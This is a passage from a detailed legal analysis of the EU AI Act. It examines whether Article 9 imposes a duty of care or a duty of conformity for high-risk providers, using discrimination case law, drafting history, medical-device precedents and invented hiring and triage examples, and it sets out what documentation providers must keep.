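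An order under Article 79 means the authority has found that the software broke the Act, which can lead to a fine for the company and may help someone who sues it. An order under Article 82 requires the company to fix the software, but the authority has found no breach.

### Rights as something other than risks

The arguments so far treat AI systems as products, and most scholars agree that the Act does too. Kaminski and Selbst (2025), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, point out that the law could have treated AI systems as bureaucratic processes instead, since they are often used in decisions about people. A post on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) says that the rules on acceptable risk belong to "the idiom of product safety, not a bill of rights". But the Act's stated aims include protecting fundamental rights, and FRA (2025), a report by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, notes that AI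 can deeply affect those rights when authorities use it to decide who receives benefits or asylum. Almada and Petit argue in *The EU AI Act* that this "medley" of product safety and fundamental rights may deliver too little of either.

The rights-based case for the conformity reading begins with Smuha and Yeung's doubt that risks to rights can be managed like risks to safety, a question Karen Yeung also took up in a separate article in 2025. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. That works for chemicals or machinery, where engineers can observe and measure the harm. Whether someone has interfered with a right is a legal judgement that depends on what the right covers and on the particular situation. Lawyers also ask whether the interference was justified as necessary in a democratic society, and few of the engineers who write technical standards have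 any training in such reasoning. Yet the rules of CENELEC, one of the European standards organisations, require a harmonised standard to contain requirements that can be checked objectively, with methods for testing them.

Suppose the hiring software wrongly marks down 40 out of 10,000 applicants because of their age. A safety engineer might report an error rate of 0.4 per cent and compare it with the rate for human recruiters. A discrimination lawyer would ask whether each of the 40 was treated worse because of age and whether anything justified it. Someone who lost a job that way has the same complaint even if the other 9,960 applicants were not wronged. If rights work like this, the precautions that lowered the number of victims do not excuse the violations that remain.

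Smuha and Yeung do not claim that the Act makes providers answerable for every such violation. They complain that most of its requirements are about whether the software works as its maker says, and protect people's rights only indirectly. They also object that the Act lets the provider judge whether a risk is acceptable when other people will bear it. The applicants over fifty might judge it differently. Their argument supports the view that the law should demand results, but it does not by itself show that the Act does.

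That step could come from the way EU courts interpret legislation. According to the introduction to Raue and colleagues, the Court of Justice reads EU laws in conformity with fundamental rights, and has all the more reason to do so with the AI Act because it mentions those rights so often. The applicants could use this argument against a careful company that relies on the principle of proportionality. But the same introduction warns against interpreting the Act's duties so broadly that they burden companies unduly, and suggests that this has already happened with some duties under the EU's data protection law.

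Human rights law does not always demand results either. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that the right to life requires the police to do what can reasonably be expected of them to protect someone from a criminal once they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate danger. This is in substance a duty of care. A software company that tries to stop employers from discriminating by accident is arguably in a similar position to the police, since it is guarding against a wrong that someone else would commit. The rights-based argument is therefore much stronger against whoever makes the discriminatory decision than against whoever supplied the tool.

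### Discrimination without fault

EU discrimination law takes a stricter approach to employers. Directive 2000/78, which covers age discrimination at work, prohibits indirect as well as direct discrimination. To decide whether the hiring case involved indirect discrimination, a court would ask three questions.

1. Did the employer use an apparently neutral criterion or practice, such as a ranking that rewards recent qualifications?
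2. Did it put people of a certain age at a particular disadvantage?
3. If so, can the employer justify it as an appropriate and necessary way of pursuing a legitimate aim?

None of these questions is about whether the employer meant to discriminate or took precautions against it. The Court of Justice has also refused to let national law make compensation depend on fault. In *Dekker* (1990), a Dutch youth centre turned down the woman its selection committee thought most suitable, because she was pregnant and its insurer would not cover the cost of her absence. The Court held that if a country uses civil liability to enforce the ban on sex discrimination, a breach is enough to make the employer fully liable. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), it ruled against a German provision that gave rejected applicants compensation for discrimination only if the employer was at fault. Both cases were about sex discrimination,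 but the Court relied mainly on the need for effective sanctions, which the directive on age discrimination also requires.

The rules of proof also favour the applicant. She must present facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none. In the equal pay case *Danfoss* (1989), the Court held that an employer with a wholly opaque pay system had to prove that the system was not discriminatory once figures showed that women earned less on average. An employer who cannot explain why its software ranked older applicants lower may likewise have to prove that the ranking was not discriminatory.

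Precautions help an employer only as evidence of justification. An employer that compared several tools and chose the one with the smallest gap between age groups will find it easier to show that its choice was necessary, but it is still liable if it cannot justify the result.

Applying this to the AI Act requires a link between the employer's liability and the provider's duties. The best link is Article 10, which requires providers to examine their data for biases likely to lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. The argument is that if the Act relies on discrimination law to define what is wrong with biased data, then software that discriminates unlawfully fails the Act's own test, whatever its provider did to prevent it. Teichmann's view that persistent systematic discrimination would probably be an unacceptable risk also supports this conclusion.

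The reply is that the applicant's claim comes from discrimination law, which the AI Act leaves in place, and does not show whether the provider complied with the Act. A restaurant can pass its hygiene inspection and still owe compensation to a customer made ill by its food. The applicant would normally sue the employer that rejected her, so a court could hold the employer liable without deciding anything about the software's provider. Kaminski and Selbst also note that the AI Act gives individuals no right of redress, so its drafters must have expected people to rely on other laws.

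The Act's history supports this reply. In 2019 an expert group convened by the Commission listed seven requirements for trustworthy AI, and the Act's requirements for high-risk systems grew out of that list, as Smuha and Yeung recount. Human oversight, technical robustness, data governance and transparency all became the subject of articles in the Act. Non-discrimination was also on the list, but no article requires a high-risk system to be free of discrimination, which is addressed mainly in the rules on data. The preamble to the 2026 amendment describes those rules as an obligation "to establish practices" for detecting, preventing and correcting bias, wording that fits a process duty.

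The reply therefore succeeds for Article 10. An unlawful outcome for the older applicants does not prove that the software's maker broke the rules on bias, although the software may still have fallen short of a level of accuracy that Article 15 required.

This is less reassuring for the company than it sounds. Discrimination is a risk to fundamental rights, so under Article 82 an authority can make the company change the software even without a breach. The 2026 amendment also confirms that national bodies enforcing the right to non-discrimination can obtain a provider's documents through the market surveillance authority when their work requires it. Suppose the company's test reports show that it checked for age bias by the usual method, but on a sample with few people over fifty. The market surveillance authority might accept the reports as evidence of adequate testing. One of the bodies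 enforcing non-discrimination could use the same reports to help a rejected applicant win her case against the employer, who would then have good reason to ask the company for its money back.

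## How far a risk must be reduced

The maker of the hiring software could have paid to test it on more applicants over fifty. Under the duty-of-care reading, a company may stop once further precautions would cost more than a reasonable firm would spend, but under the conformity reading it must continue until the remaining risk falls within whatever limit the Act sets, even if that is expensive.

Any limit the Act sets on how far a risk must be reduced is in Article 9, on risk management. The article covers only risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated". The provider must reduce them "in as far as technically feasible", and the risk that remains must be "judged to be acceptable". "Reasonably" is a familiar term in negligence law, but "technically feasible" sounds much stricter, and no court has yet had to reconcile the two.

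### Article 9 paragraph by paragraph

Suppose a company sells hospitals triage software that uses patients' symptoms on arrival at the emergency department to propose their place in the queue. Annex III lists such systems, so Article 9 will apply to them from December 2027. The quotations below follow the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 9*.

Paragraph 1 requires a documented risk management system, which under paragraph 2 is a "continuous iterative process" in four steps.

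1. The provider identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks when hospitals use the software as intended. One is that it puts a patient with unusual heart-attack symptoms too far down the queue.
2. It estimates and evaluates the risks that may emerge in intended use and in reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a nurse accepting every proposal without looking.
3. It evaluates any other risks that show up in the data it collects after sale.
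4. It adopts "appropriate and targeted" measures against the known and foreseeable risks of intended use.

Taken alone, paragraph 2 would let the provider evaluate the risk posed by the inattentive nurse without reducing it, because the duty to adopt measures refers only to the risks of intended use. Paragraph 5 largely closes this gap by requiring the provider to reduce all the risks it has "identified and evaluated".

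Paragraph 3 limits Article 9 to risks that the provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through the system's development or design, or by supplying adequate technical information. If a hospital has too few nurses to act on the ranking, the resulting harm to patients is a risk outside Article 9, because no change to the software could prevent it.

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to consider the side effects and interactions of the requirements, with a view to "minimising risks more effectively while achieving an appropriate balance" in how it carries them out. For example, a long explanation next to each ranking may help the nurse oversee the software, but it also takes time to read.

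Paragraph 5 contains the limit. The provider's measures must bring both the "relevant residual risk associated with each hazard" and the overall residual risk of the system to an acceptable level. A system with fifty small risks could therefore pass on each of them and fail on the total. In choosing its measures, the provider must ensure:

- elimination or reduction of the risks, as far as technically feasible, "through adequate design and development";
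- where appropriate, mitigation and control measures for risks that it cannot eliminate;
- information for deployers and, where appropriate, training.

Safety engineers usually treat these as an order of preference, with design first and warnings last. The Act doesn't expressly say so, but it reserves controls for risks the provider "cannot" eliminate, which implies that the provider has tried to eliminate them first. A warning in the manual about unusual heart attacks would not replace a fix the company could build.

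Paragraphs 6 to 8 cover testing, which may take place in real-world conditions and must happen before sale. The provider tests against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so it has to choose a pass mark before it sees the results. For instance, it might decide that the software may give the lowest priority to no more than one heart-attack patient in a thousand. If the software then does worse than that, the provider will struggle to argue that the risk was acceptable all along.

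Paragraph 9 requires the provider to consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Paragraph 10 lets companies that already manage risks under another EU law combine the two procedures.

### Whether "reasonably" lets in cost

Article 9 never mentions cost, so the duty-of-care reading has to infer it from another word, most obviously "reasonably" in paragraph 3. On this argument, a provider cannot "reasonably" mitigate a risk that it could reduce only at absurd expense. The risk would therefore fall outside Article 9, and the stricter wording about technical feasibility would not apply.

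There are two problems with this. First, paragraph 3 determines which risks Article 9 covers, whereas the company wants to be excused from particular safeguards. Suppose a cheap change to the triage software would prevent a third of the missed heart attacks, and an expensive one would prevent half of the rest. The company can do something reasonable about the risk, so Article 9 covers it, and paragraph 5 then requires the company to reduce it as far as technically feasible. Nothing in paragraph 3 would let the company stop after the cheap change. Cost would help the company only if every useful measure, including a warning, were unreasonably expensive.

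Another problem with the argument is that a risk excluded from Article 9 is also excluded from the acceptability test. The rule that ought to keep the product off the market would then not cover a grave danger that nobody could fix at a sensible price. The company could answer that the system's "overall residual risk" still includes such dangers, or that authorities could deal with them under Articles 79 and 82. Either answer would concede that paragraph 3 does not give the company the exemption it wanted.

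On the conformity reading, paragraph 3 limits the provider's duty to risks that a software maker can influence, and leaves staffing levels and hospital budgets to others. This explains most of the sentence but makes "reasonably" almost redundant, since the reference to design and information already sets that limit. The word therefore probably makes some allowance for practicality.

Other words in Article 9 give a stronger basis for considering cost, because they describe the measures themselves. The measures must be "appropriate and targeted", the design must be "adequate", and there must be "an appropriate balance" in carrying out the requirements. A company that spent its whole safety budget on one rare fault and ignored more common ones would hardly have targeted its measures well. These words let a provider choose sensibly among safeguards, but it is less clear that they let it reject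 an effective safeguard because of its cost.

### How the wording changed

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have required providers to reduce risks "as far as possible". Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023), in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, compared that text with the amendments proposed by the Council and the Parliament. They thought the Commission's standard was unworkable, because a developer can always take one more measure against a risk and needs to know where to stop. They preferred the Parliament's version, which in their view introduced the kind of weighing that courts do in negligence cases.

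In late 2023, the Council of the European Union set the three drafts beside the emerging agreement in a negotiating document, which shows much of what happened to these proposals. The table also covers the Act as adopted.

| Proposed wording | Who wanted it | In the final Article 9? |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce risks "as far as possible" | Commission, Council | No |
| Reduce risks as far as "technically feasible" | Parliament | Yes, 9(5)(a) |
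| Cover only risks that the provider can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate | Council | Yes, 9(3) |
| Cover only the risks "most likely to occur" | Council | No |
| "Appropriate and targeted" measures | Parliament | Yes, 9(2)(d) |
| Remaining risk "reasonably judged to be acceptable" | Parliament | Yes, but without "reasonably" |
| Weigh measures against the system's "potential benefits and intended goals" | Parliament | No |
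| Tell deployers the "reasoned judgements" about remaining risks | Parliament | No |
| Involve experts and outside stakeholders where relevant | Parliament | No, but recital 65 recommends it |
| Testing need not "go beyond what is necessary" | Commission, Parliament | No |

The legislators accepted reasonableness as a test of which risks count. They left it out of the judgement of acceptability and the weighing of safeguards against benefits, the two places where it would have governed how much a provider must do about those risks. This is probably the best argument from the drafting history for a strict interpretation.

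It has limits, because negotiators drop words for many reasons, including that they think them superfluous. "Technically feasible" also came from the Parliament, the institution that most favoured reasonableness, so its members may well have meant the phrase as a relaxation. In the same amendments, the Parliament softened Article 15, changing a flat requirement that systems be resilient to errors to a requirement that they be "as resilient as possible".

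On the other hand, the Parliament did not propose tying feasibility to the market in Article 9, though it did in Article 10. Its draft of Article 10 would have required good data only as far as was "technically feasible according to the specific market segment" or scope of application. That would have given a small supplier in a low-price market grounds to argue that less was feasible for it. The negotiators did not accept the wording.

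Article 9 can also be compared with the 2026 ban on sexual imagery, which refers to "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. According to the preamble published in the Official Journal of the European Union, these measures should be "reasonable for the specific AI system". The duty-of-care reading depends on "reasonable" describing the safeguards, as it does here but not in Article 9. However, the legislators wrote the ban two years after the original Act and for a different purpose, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

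### Who decides what is acceptable

The phrase "judged to be acceptable" does not specify who makes the judgment. In most cases the provider will make it first, because it assesses its own system before sale. A market surveillance authority may consider the question later, and a court after that.

The authority could ask whether the remaining risk is in fact acceptable, in which case even a careful provider can be wrong. Or it could ask whether a competent provider might fairly have thought so on the information it had, which leaves room for honest disagreement. The Parliament's phrase "reasonably judged" would have fitted the second, more lenient test quite well, but the adopted wording fits either. It cannot sensibly mean that the provider's own opinion is enough, because then any provider that had written down a favourable opinion would pass.

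Fraser and Bello y Villarino favoured a reasonableness test, but like Smuha and Yeung they were uneasy about providers judging risks that other people bear. They also doubted that standards bodies should decide, because people from the technology industry dominate those bodies. They quoted the Commission, which had called judging acceptable risk for society "an eminently political responsibility". They proposed that regulators issue guidance and that the people affected have a real say.

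The Act gives them part of this. Article 96 requires the Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 8 to 15, and under recital 65 providers should document and explain their choice of measures. But a recital is not binding by itself, and a patient in the emergency department has no right under Article 9 to be heard on how much risk the triage software may pose. The lenient approach would therefore leave much of the decision to the provider, who has the most to gain from it, so authorities have good reason to judge for themselves.

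### What happened with medical devices

The Commission took the phrase "as far as possible" from medical device law, where, as Fraser and Bello y Villarino explain, it had already caused trouble. Device manufacturers manage risks according to an international standard, ISO 14971, which once treated the phrase as much the same as ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable"), so manufacturers could take cost into account. They also commonly scored risks by probability and severity, and did nothing to reduce those with the lowest scores.

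After the Commission objected in 2010, the International Organization for Standardization worked with it to clarify that manufacturers selling in Europe had to reduce all risks as far as possible, "without there being room for economic considerations".

The notified bodies, which certify the devices, reported that manufacturers no longer knew when to stop reducing risk. Some consultants told clients who wanted to track the economics of risk to "create a separate document for that purpose". Fraser and Bello y Villarino see this as advice to conceal the calculation, and conclude that an impossibly strict rule encourages companies to fudge their compliance. The advice does not show how many manufacturers followed it, but it is easy to believe that companies went on counting costs after the Commission told them not to.

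The state of the art replaced the calculation. Assessors came to accept up-to-date safety measures as evidence that a manufacturer had reduced risks as far as possible, and "up to date" seems to have meant roughly what good companies in the industry were doing. Cost presumably became a factor again as a result, since companies do not usually adopt measures they cannot afford.

Current medical-device law requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible, but only "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". An electrosurgical unit, for example, uses electric current to cut tissue. Turning the power down would make it safer, but below a certain level it would no longer work, so the manufacturer need not go that far. This exception protects the device's usefulness, and a manufacturer can't rely on it merely because reducing a risk would be expensive.

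Article 9 borrows much of the medical-device wording but omits this definition. The omission matters less for triage software than for hiring software. A triage safeguard that slowed the queue would endanger patients, and the provider could count that danger as part of the overall risk. If a bias check doubles the time recruiters spend on each vacancy, the employer loses money, but nobody's health, safety or rights suffer, and Article 9 gives the provider no obvious way to count that loss.

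### How much of the 2023 criticism still applies

The phrase that Fraser and Bello y Villarino attacked was replaced, but much of their complaint also applies to the new one, "technically feasible". A developer can nearly always build one more check, so the new phrase sets little limit either. They accepted it partly because the Commission had no record of interpreting it literally, but they warned that it would be workable only if authorities interpreted it narrowly, in light of the other reasonableness language in the Parliament's draft. Several of the passages they were relying on were left out of the Act, so the case for a narrow interpretation is now weaker.

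They expected the state of the art to fill the gap for AI, as it had for medical devices. That is still likely, because Article 8 measures compliance with all the requirements against the state of the art. They also warned that if the state of the art means what leading companies do, the standard of safety may fall when those companies decide to take more risk. Their example was Google, which had announced that it would "recalibrate" the level of AI risk it accepted to avoid losing ground to OpenAI.

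They would have preferred ALARP, with its test of gross disproportion. The legislators did not adopt it, although Teichmann interprets the final text in much the same way. They also argued that a reasonable test should sometimes keep a product off the market even after its maker has done everything feasible, if the remaining danger outweighs the benefits. Article 9(5) has a similar effect, since the remaining risk must be acceptable as well as technically hard to reduce.

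### The dispute over British workplaces

The EU's top court has dealt with a similar argument about cost in workplace safety law. A 1989 directive gave employers "a duty to ensure the safety and health of workers". British law required this only "so far as is reasonably practicable". Lord Justice Asquith explained those words in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), in a passage McDonald (2007) quotes in *Being reasonable*. The employer weighs the risk against the money, time and trouble of averting it, and escapes liability only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

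The Commission took the United Kingdom to court in 2005, arguing that an employer was responsible for any harmful event at work except in the exceptional circumstances listed in the directive. The British government replied that the directive imposed no duty of result, and that British courts applied the test objectively, regardless of the employer's wealth.

The European Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's case in *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (2007). It held that the duty to "ensure" safety did not in itself make employers liable without fault. The Commission had pointed out that Britain and Ireland asked for the words "reasonably practicable" in the directive and that the other negotiators refused. The court would not infer strict liability from that refusal. It noted that the two countries had wanted the clause because common-law courts tend to read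 absolute duties literally.

The remaining question was how much an employer must do to prevent accidents. The Commission lost on this point mainly because it argued its case badly. It conceded that employers need not remove every risk, but it did not explain clearly what the directive required instead. In proceedings of this kind, the Commission must prove the infringement and cannot rely on presumptions.

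Advocate General Mengozzi, who gave the Court an independent opinion before it ruled, also recommended dismissal, but he thought the British test was incompatible with the directive. He thought the question was whether it was "objectively speaking, technically feasible to eliminate or reduce a risk". In his view, the directive did not permit weighing costs against harm, even if the result would rarely favour the employer. The judges neither adopted nor rejected this view. McDonald called the opinion highly persuasive and expected the Court to follow it if the Commission returned with a better argument.

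The Court decided that the Commission had not proved that cost is irrelevant to the employer's duty, which does not establish that cost is relevant. Trade unions took the judgment as a defeat, and ETUI-REHS's *ETUC fears for recent ECJ judgement on workers’ health and safety* (2007) overstated it by saying that the Court had accepted financial limits on the duty.

The judgment weakens two arguments for the conformity reading of the AI Act. Article 16 requires providers to "ensure" that their systems comply, but the Court did not treat that verb as enough to create liability without fault. Negotiators also deleted "reasonably" before "judged" in Article 9, but if refusing to write "reasonably practicable" into the directive did not prove that employers faced strict liability, this deletion does not prove much about providers.

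The judgment does not, however, make the British test part of Article 9. It concerned how one country had put a directive into national law. The AI Act is a regulation and applies directly, so no national parliament can add "so far as is reasonably practicable" to it.

The Advocate General's opinion counts against the duty-of-care reading, because he used "technically feasible" for a test that excludes cost, and Article 9 now uses the same words. But one non-binding opinion on another law does not settle what they mean in the AI Act. He relied on the priority that EU workplace law gives workers over businesses, whereas the AI Act's stated aims include supporting innovation as well as ensuring a high level of protection.

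### Three tests applied to one safeguard

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the triage software occasionally ranks a seriously ill patient too low. The provider could add a second model that rechecks everyone near the bottom of the queue, which would prevent one serious injury every five years on average. If such an injury counts as 500,000 euros of harm, the safeguard prevents 500,000 ÷ 5 = 100,000 euros of expected harm a year. It might cost 150,000 euros a year to run, or 400,000.

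| Test | When the provider must add the safeguard | At 150,000 euros | At 400,000 euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost against benefit | Its cost is no more than the harm it prevents (100,000) | No | No |
| Gross disproportion, with a factor of three | Its cost is no more than three times that harm (300,000) | Yes | No |
| Technical feasibility | The provider can build it and it works | Yes | Yes |

The factor of three is an assumption. The passage from *Edwards* gives no number, and Fraser and Bello y Villarino note that some risk managers use a higher factor for more serious risks. With a factor of five, the limit would be 500,000 euros and the more expensive safeguard would be compulsory too. The limit depends just as much on the estimate of harm, which the provider makes, at least initially. If the provider estimated the harm at 50,000 euros instead of 100,000, the limit at a factor of three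 would fall to 150,000, and even the cheaper version would only just be compulsory.

A test of technical feasibility avoids these calculations because it ignores both what a safeguard costs and how much harm it prevents. The answer would be the same if the safeguard cost four million euros, or if it prevented only a hundred euros of harm a year. A provider that took the test literally would keep adding checks until hospitals could no longer afford the software, and patients might then be worse off with a tired nurse and no software. Guidance on the medical-device standard similarly says that a device is unavailable if it is unaffordable, but it also warns companies not to use economics to excuse unnecessary risk.

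Of the three, the simple comparison of cost and benefit fits Article 9 worst. The legislators considered but left out a rule that would have weighed safeguards against benefits, and nothing in the adopted text suggests that a working safeguard becomes optional once it costs slightly more than the harm it prevents. So at 150,000 euros the provider would probably have to add the second model. Ordinary negligence law might well have excused the provider from doing so, although judges in negligence cases seldom calculate this precisely and mostly look for an obvious disproportion between cost and harm.

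At a cost of 400,000 euros, the answer is uncertain. On the wording alone, the provider has to pay. But authorities must apply the Act proportionately, and the medical-device experience suggests that companies will quietly ignore a duty with no stopping point. The most likely outcome in practice is therefore some version of gross disproportion, supported by the words "appropriate and targeted". A defender of the duty-of-care reading could accept that, because it would still be a duty to take precautions, though a much more demanding one than most companies owe in negligence.

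But it would not be the whole of Article 9. Suppose the provider adds the second model and the software still puts one heart-attack patient in twenty at the bottom of the queue. If that risk is unacceptable, the provider may not sell the software, however much it has spent. On this point the conformity reading is stronger, unless authorities defer to the provider's own judgement of what is acceptable.

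The hiring company would find the calculation harder, because there is no obvious way to put a price on being turned down because of one's age, but often it won't need to. Finding more applicants over fifty for its test sample would have cost little compared with the harm at stake, so a company that didn't do so would probably fail all three tests. If it did test properly and no existing method could have revealed the problem, it would pass all three, and its case would depend on whether the remaining bias was acceptable.

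## What a high-risk provider must be able to show

An authority checking how far a provider has reduced a risk will depend largely on the provider's own records. The Act specifies what those records must contain, and the provider must produce most of them before it sells the system. The hiring company will need them from 2 December 2027.

The table follows the order in which the company would produce the evidence. It relies on the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

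| Evidence | When the provider produces it | How long the provider must keep it |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and data records (Articles 9 and 10) | During development, with updates | 10 years, as part of the two sets of documents below |
| Test reports (Article 9, Annex IV) | During development and before sale | 10 years |
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | Before sale, with updates | 10 years |
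| Quality management documents (Article 17) | Before sale, with updates | 10 years |
| Declaration of conformity (Article 47, Annex V) | Before sale | 10 years |
| Logs (Articles 12 and 19) | Automatically, while the system is in use | At least six months |
| Post-market monitoring plan (Article 72) | Before sale | 10 years |
| Serious-incident reports (Article 73) | Within 2, 10 or 15 days | No period stated |

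The ten years start when the system goes on the market. Member states must also make rules for keeping the documents available if the provider goes bankrupt, which matters in a field with many start-ups. A provider outside the EU must appoint a representative inside it, who keeps the main documents for the same ten years. A representative who has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the authority why.

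### The data behind the ranking

The risk in this example is that the software gives lower scores to women returning from career breaks. All the figures are invented.

The company trained its software on 200,000 past applications and treated the applicants who were hired as the good ones. Article 10 requires its data practices to cover where the data came from, how staff labelled and cleaned it, what biases and gaps it may have, and what the company assumes the data measures. A past hiring decision shows whom a recruiter preferred, and some recruiters may have been wary of anyone with a two-year gap in their work history. If the company never wrote down its assumption that "hired" means "suitable", nobody may have thought to question it.

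Annex IV requires accuracy figures for specific groups of people but does not name the groups, so the provider also has to choose which ones to test. A company that compared only men with women might find no difference on average and miss a large one among women who had taken time off work. The risk is still foreseeable, because women take most of the long career breaks to look after children, so a ranking that penalises such breaks could amount to indirect sex discrimination.

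To run the test, the company needs to know which applicants are women and which have had a break. Neither fact belongs to the special categories of personal data, such as health or ethnic origin, that EU law protects most strictly, but the reason for a break may, if the applicant was ill. The new Article 4a, as published in the Official Journal of the European Union, allows the company to use such data to detect and correct bias only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be adequate. The company must record why it needed the data, and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. An authority that opens the file in 2032 may therefore find the test report without all the data behind it, and be unable to repeat the test.

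### The file on one risk

The Act does not prescribe a layout for risk records. A good entry for this risk might look like this.

| Entry | Contents (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Risk | The software ranks women returning after a break of a year or more below comparable applicants without a break. Likely cause: employers in the training data hired fewer people with gaps. |
| Threshold, set on 1 March 2027 | The gap in the share reaching the top fifth of the ranking, whom employers usually interview, must be at most 2 percentage points. The upper end of its 95 per cent confidence interval must be at most 4. |
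| Test | 2,000 applications from returning women and 2,000 from comparable applicants, matched by occupation, qualifications and years worked. The software has not seen any of them in training. |
| Estimate, 20 March 2027 | 13 per cent of the returning women reach the top fifth, against 20 per cent of the others. The software ranks about 6,000 returning women a year, so the gap of 7 points would cost about 420 of them an interview. Severity: high. |
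| Measure chosen | Retrain the software to count total years worked instead of unbroken years. Accuracy stays at 95 per cent. |
| Alternative rejected: remove all dates | The gap falls to 0.5 points, but accuracy falls to 88 per cent because the software can no longer tell recent experience from old. |
| Alternative rejected: add points to returning women's scores | This closes the gap but treats applicants differently because of their sex, and does nothing for men who took breaks. |
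| Alternative rejected: only warn employers | The gap stays at 7 points although a change of design can reduce it. |
| Remaining risk, 14 May 2027 | On a fresh sample of the same size, 19 per cent against 20. The gap of 1 point would cost about 60 women a year an interview. Judged acceptable; signed by the heads of product and compliance. |
| Not known | Only 90 women in the sample had breaks of more than five years, too few for a reliable figure. The instructions for use state this. |
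| What reopens the decision | A gap above 4 points in any quarter or above 2 over a year; a pattern of complaints; a new version of the model; sale in a new country or industry. |

The second half of the threshold deals with luck. A confidence interval is a range of values for the true gap that fit the test result reasonably well. For the final test, the margin on either side of the measured gap is about

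1.96 × √(0.19 × 0.81 / 2,000 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 2,000) ≈ 0.025,

or 2.5 percentage points. The interval therefore runs from −1.5 to 3.5 points, and the software passes. If the company had tested only 200 people in each group and found the same gap of 1 point, the margin would have been almost 8 points. The result would then have been compatible with no bias at all or with a gap of nearly 9 points, so it would have said very little about the software.

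The dates also show that the company fixed its threshold before the test, as Article 9(8) requires. Annex IV requires the responsible people to date and sign the test reports. If the company had set the threshold after seeing the first result, it might have been tempted to choose 8 points.

Annex IV requires the provider to document the rationale for its key design choices and its decisions about "any possible tradeoff" between technical solutions. The Act does not expressly require a list of rejected alternatives, but it is hard to document these decisions without saying what else was possible. Here the company needs a good explanation for not removing all dates, which was technically feasible and would have reduced the gap further. Its reason is that the change would have made the ranking worse for applicants in general, including many of the returning women. Saving its engineers another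 month of work would be a much weaker reason under Article 9.

On the duty-of-care reading, this file is most of the company's defence, because it shows that the company found a risk that was not obvious, fixed it, checked the fix and decided what would make it look again. The remaining risk matters most on the conformity reading, because an authority could accept every step of the process and still think that 60 lost interviews a year are too many, or that the company should not sell the software to employers who often see very long breaks until it has tested more of them.

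### The technical documentation

The risk file forms part of a much larger body of documents. Annex IV lists the minimum contents of the technical documentation, so far as they apply to the system:

1. a general description of the system, including its purpose, versions, user interface and instructions for use;
2. how the provider developed it, with the design choices, training data, oversight measures, test reports and security measures;
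3. how it performs and how people can monitor and control it, including its accuracy for specific groups and its foreseeable unintended outcomes;
4. why the performance metrics are appropriate;
5. the risk management system;
6. changes over the system's life;
7. the harmonised standards that the provider applied, or a detailed description of what it did instead;
8. a copy of the declaration of conformity;
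9. the arrangements for monitoring the system after sale.

Under the fourth item, the hiring company would have to defend its choice of the top fifth. Some employers interview only one applicant in twenty, and the gap for returning women might be wider at that level. A company that knows some of its customers do this should probably test both levels.

Item 2 includes any ready-made components from other companies. If the hiring software runs on another company's language model, its maker may know little about how that model treats gaps in a CV. Article 25(4) requires the two companies to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source tools are exempt unless the tool is a general-purpose model. A maker that signed a contract without these terms would have trouble blaming its supplier for gaps in its file.

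Much of the documentation that Annex IV requires is about how the company worked, which fits the duty-of-care reading. But the documentation's purpose, in the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 11* page, is to "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies". The company describes its methods as evidence about the software, so describing them well would not be enough if the software were poor.

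Since the 2026 amendment, small and medium-sized companies and "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 employees, may provide the Annex IV information in a simplified manner. Those that do must use a form designed by the Commission, which notified bodies must accept. The form does not appear to be public yet. It could make the description of the hiring software considerably shorter, but a start-up would still have to find and address the career-break problem.

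### Quality management and the declaration

The quality management system required by Article 17 covers how the company works, whereas the technical documentation covers a single AI system. It must consist of written policies, procedures and instructions on thirteen matters, including design control, testing and its frequency, data management, incident reporting, contact with authorities, and the responsibilities of management and staff.

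For the career-break risk, these documents should show who may set a threshold, who checks the test and who can stop a release. An authority would want to know if the sales director can overrule the person responsible for testing. In July 2026 the standards bodies published the first standard written to support the Act, and it covers this subject, as CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) explains.

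A provider may fit its quality management to its size. The Commission still has to issue guidelines on which elements independent small and medium-sized companies may simplify. A company with twelve employees can do without a compliance department, but it needs someone whose job includes rerunning the career-break test.

The company then assesses its own conformity under Annex VI. It checks that its quality management meets Article 17, examines the technical documentation to decide whether the software meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and monitoring are consistent with the documentation. So most of the assessment consists of reading the documentation critically, and the people who do this may also have written it.

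A notified body assessing a biometric system under Annex VII can demand further evidence, run its own tests and get access to the training data and, if nothing else is sufficient, the trained model. No outsider has to do any of this for the hiring software before it is sold, so the first independent person to read the career-break file may be an official already investigating a complaint.

Finally, someone at the company signs the EU declaration of conformity, giving their name and function. Under Annex V, the declaration must state that the system conforms to the Act and that the provider issues the declaration under its sole responsibility. Because the software processes personal data, the declaration must also state that the system complies with EU data protection law. Annex V does not include a statement that the company took reasonable care.

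The company uploads the declaration and the instructions for use to the EU database, where anyone can read them. The technical documentation stays with the company. A returning applicant could therefore learn from the instructions that the company has no reliable figure for breaks of more than five years, but she could not look up the test.

### Logs, monitoring and incidents

Once employers start using the software, it must record events automatically. Article 12 requires logs that help identify risks and significant changes and support monitoring, but it specifies their contents only for remote biometric identification. For hiring software, a sensible log would contain the date, the model version, the score and whether the recruiter overrode it.

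The provider and the employer must each keep the logs under their control for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose", and for at least six months. The minimum may be too short. Suppose a woman learns eight months after her rejection that colleagues with similar careers had the same experience. If six months was the appropriate period, the company could lawfully have deleted the record of her score. The company should therefore consider how long after a rejection people can still bring a claim. Data protection law may favour a shorter period, since it discourages keeping personal data longer than necessary.

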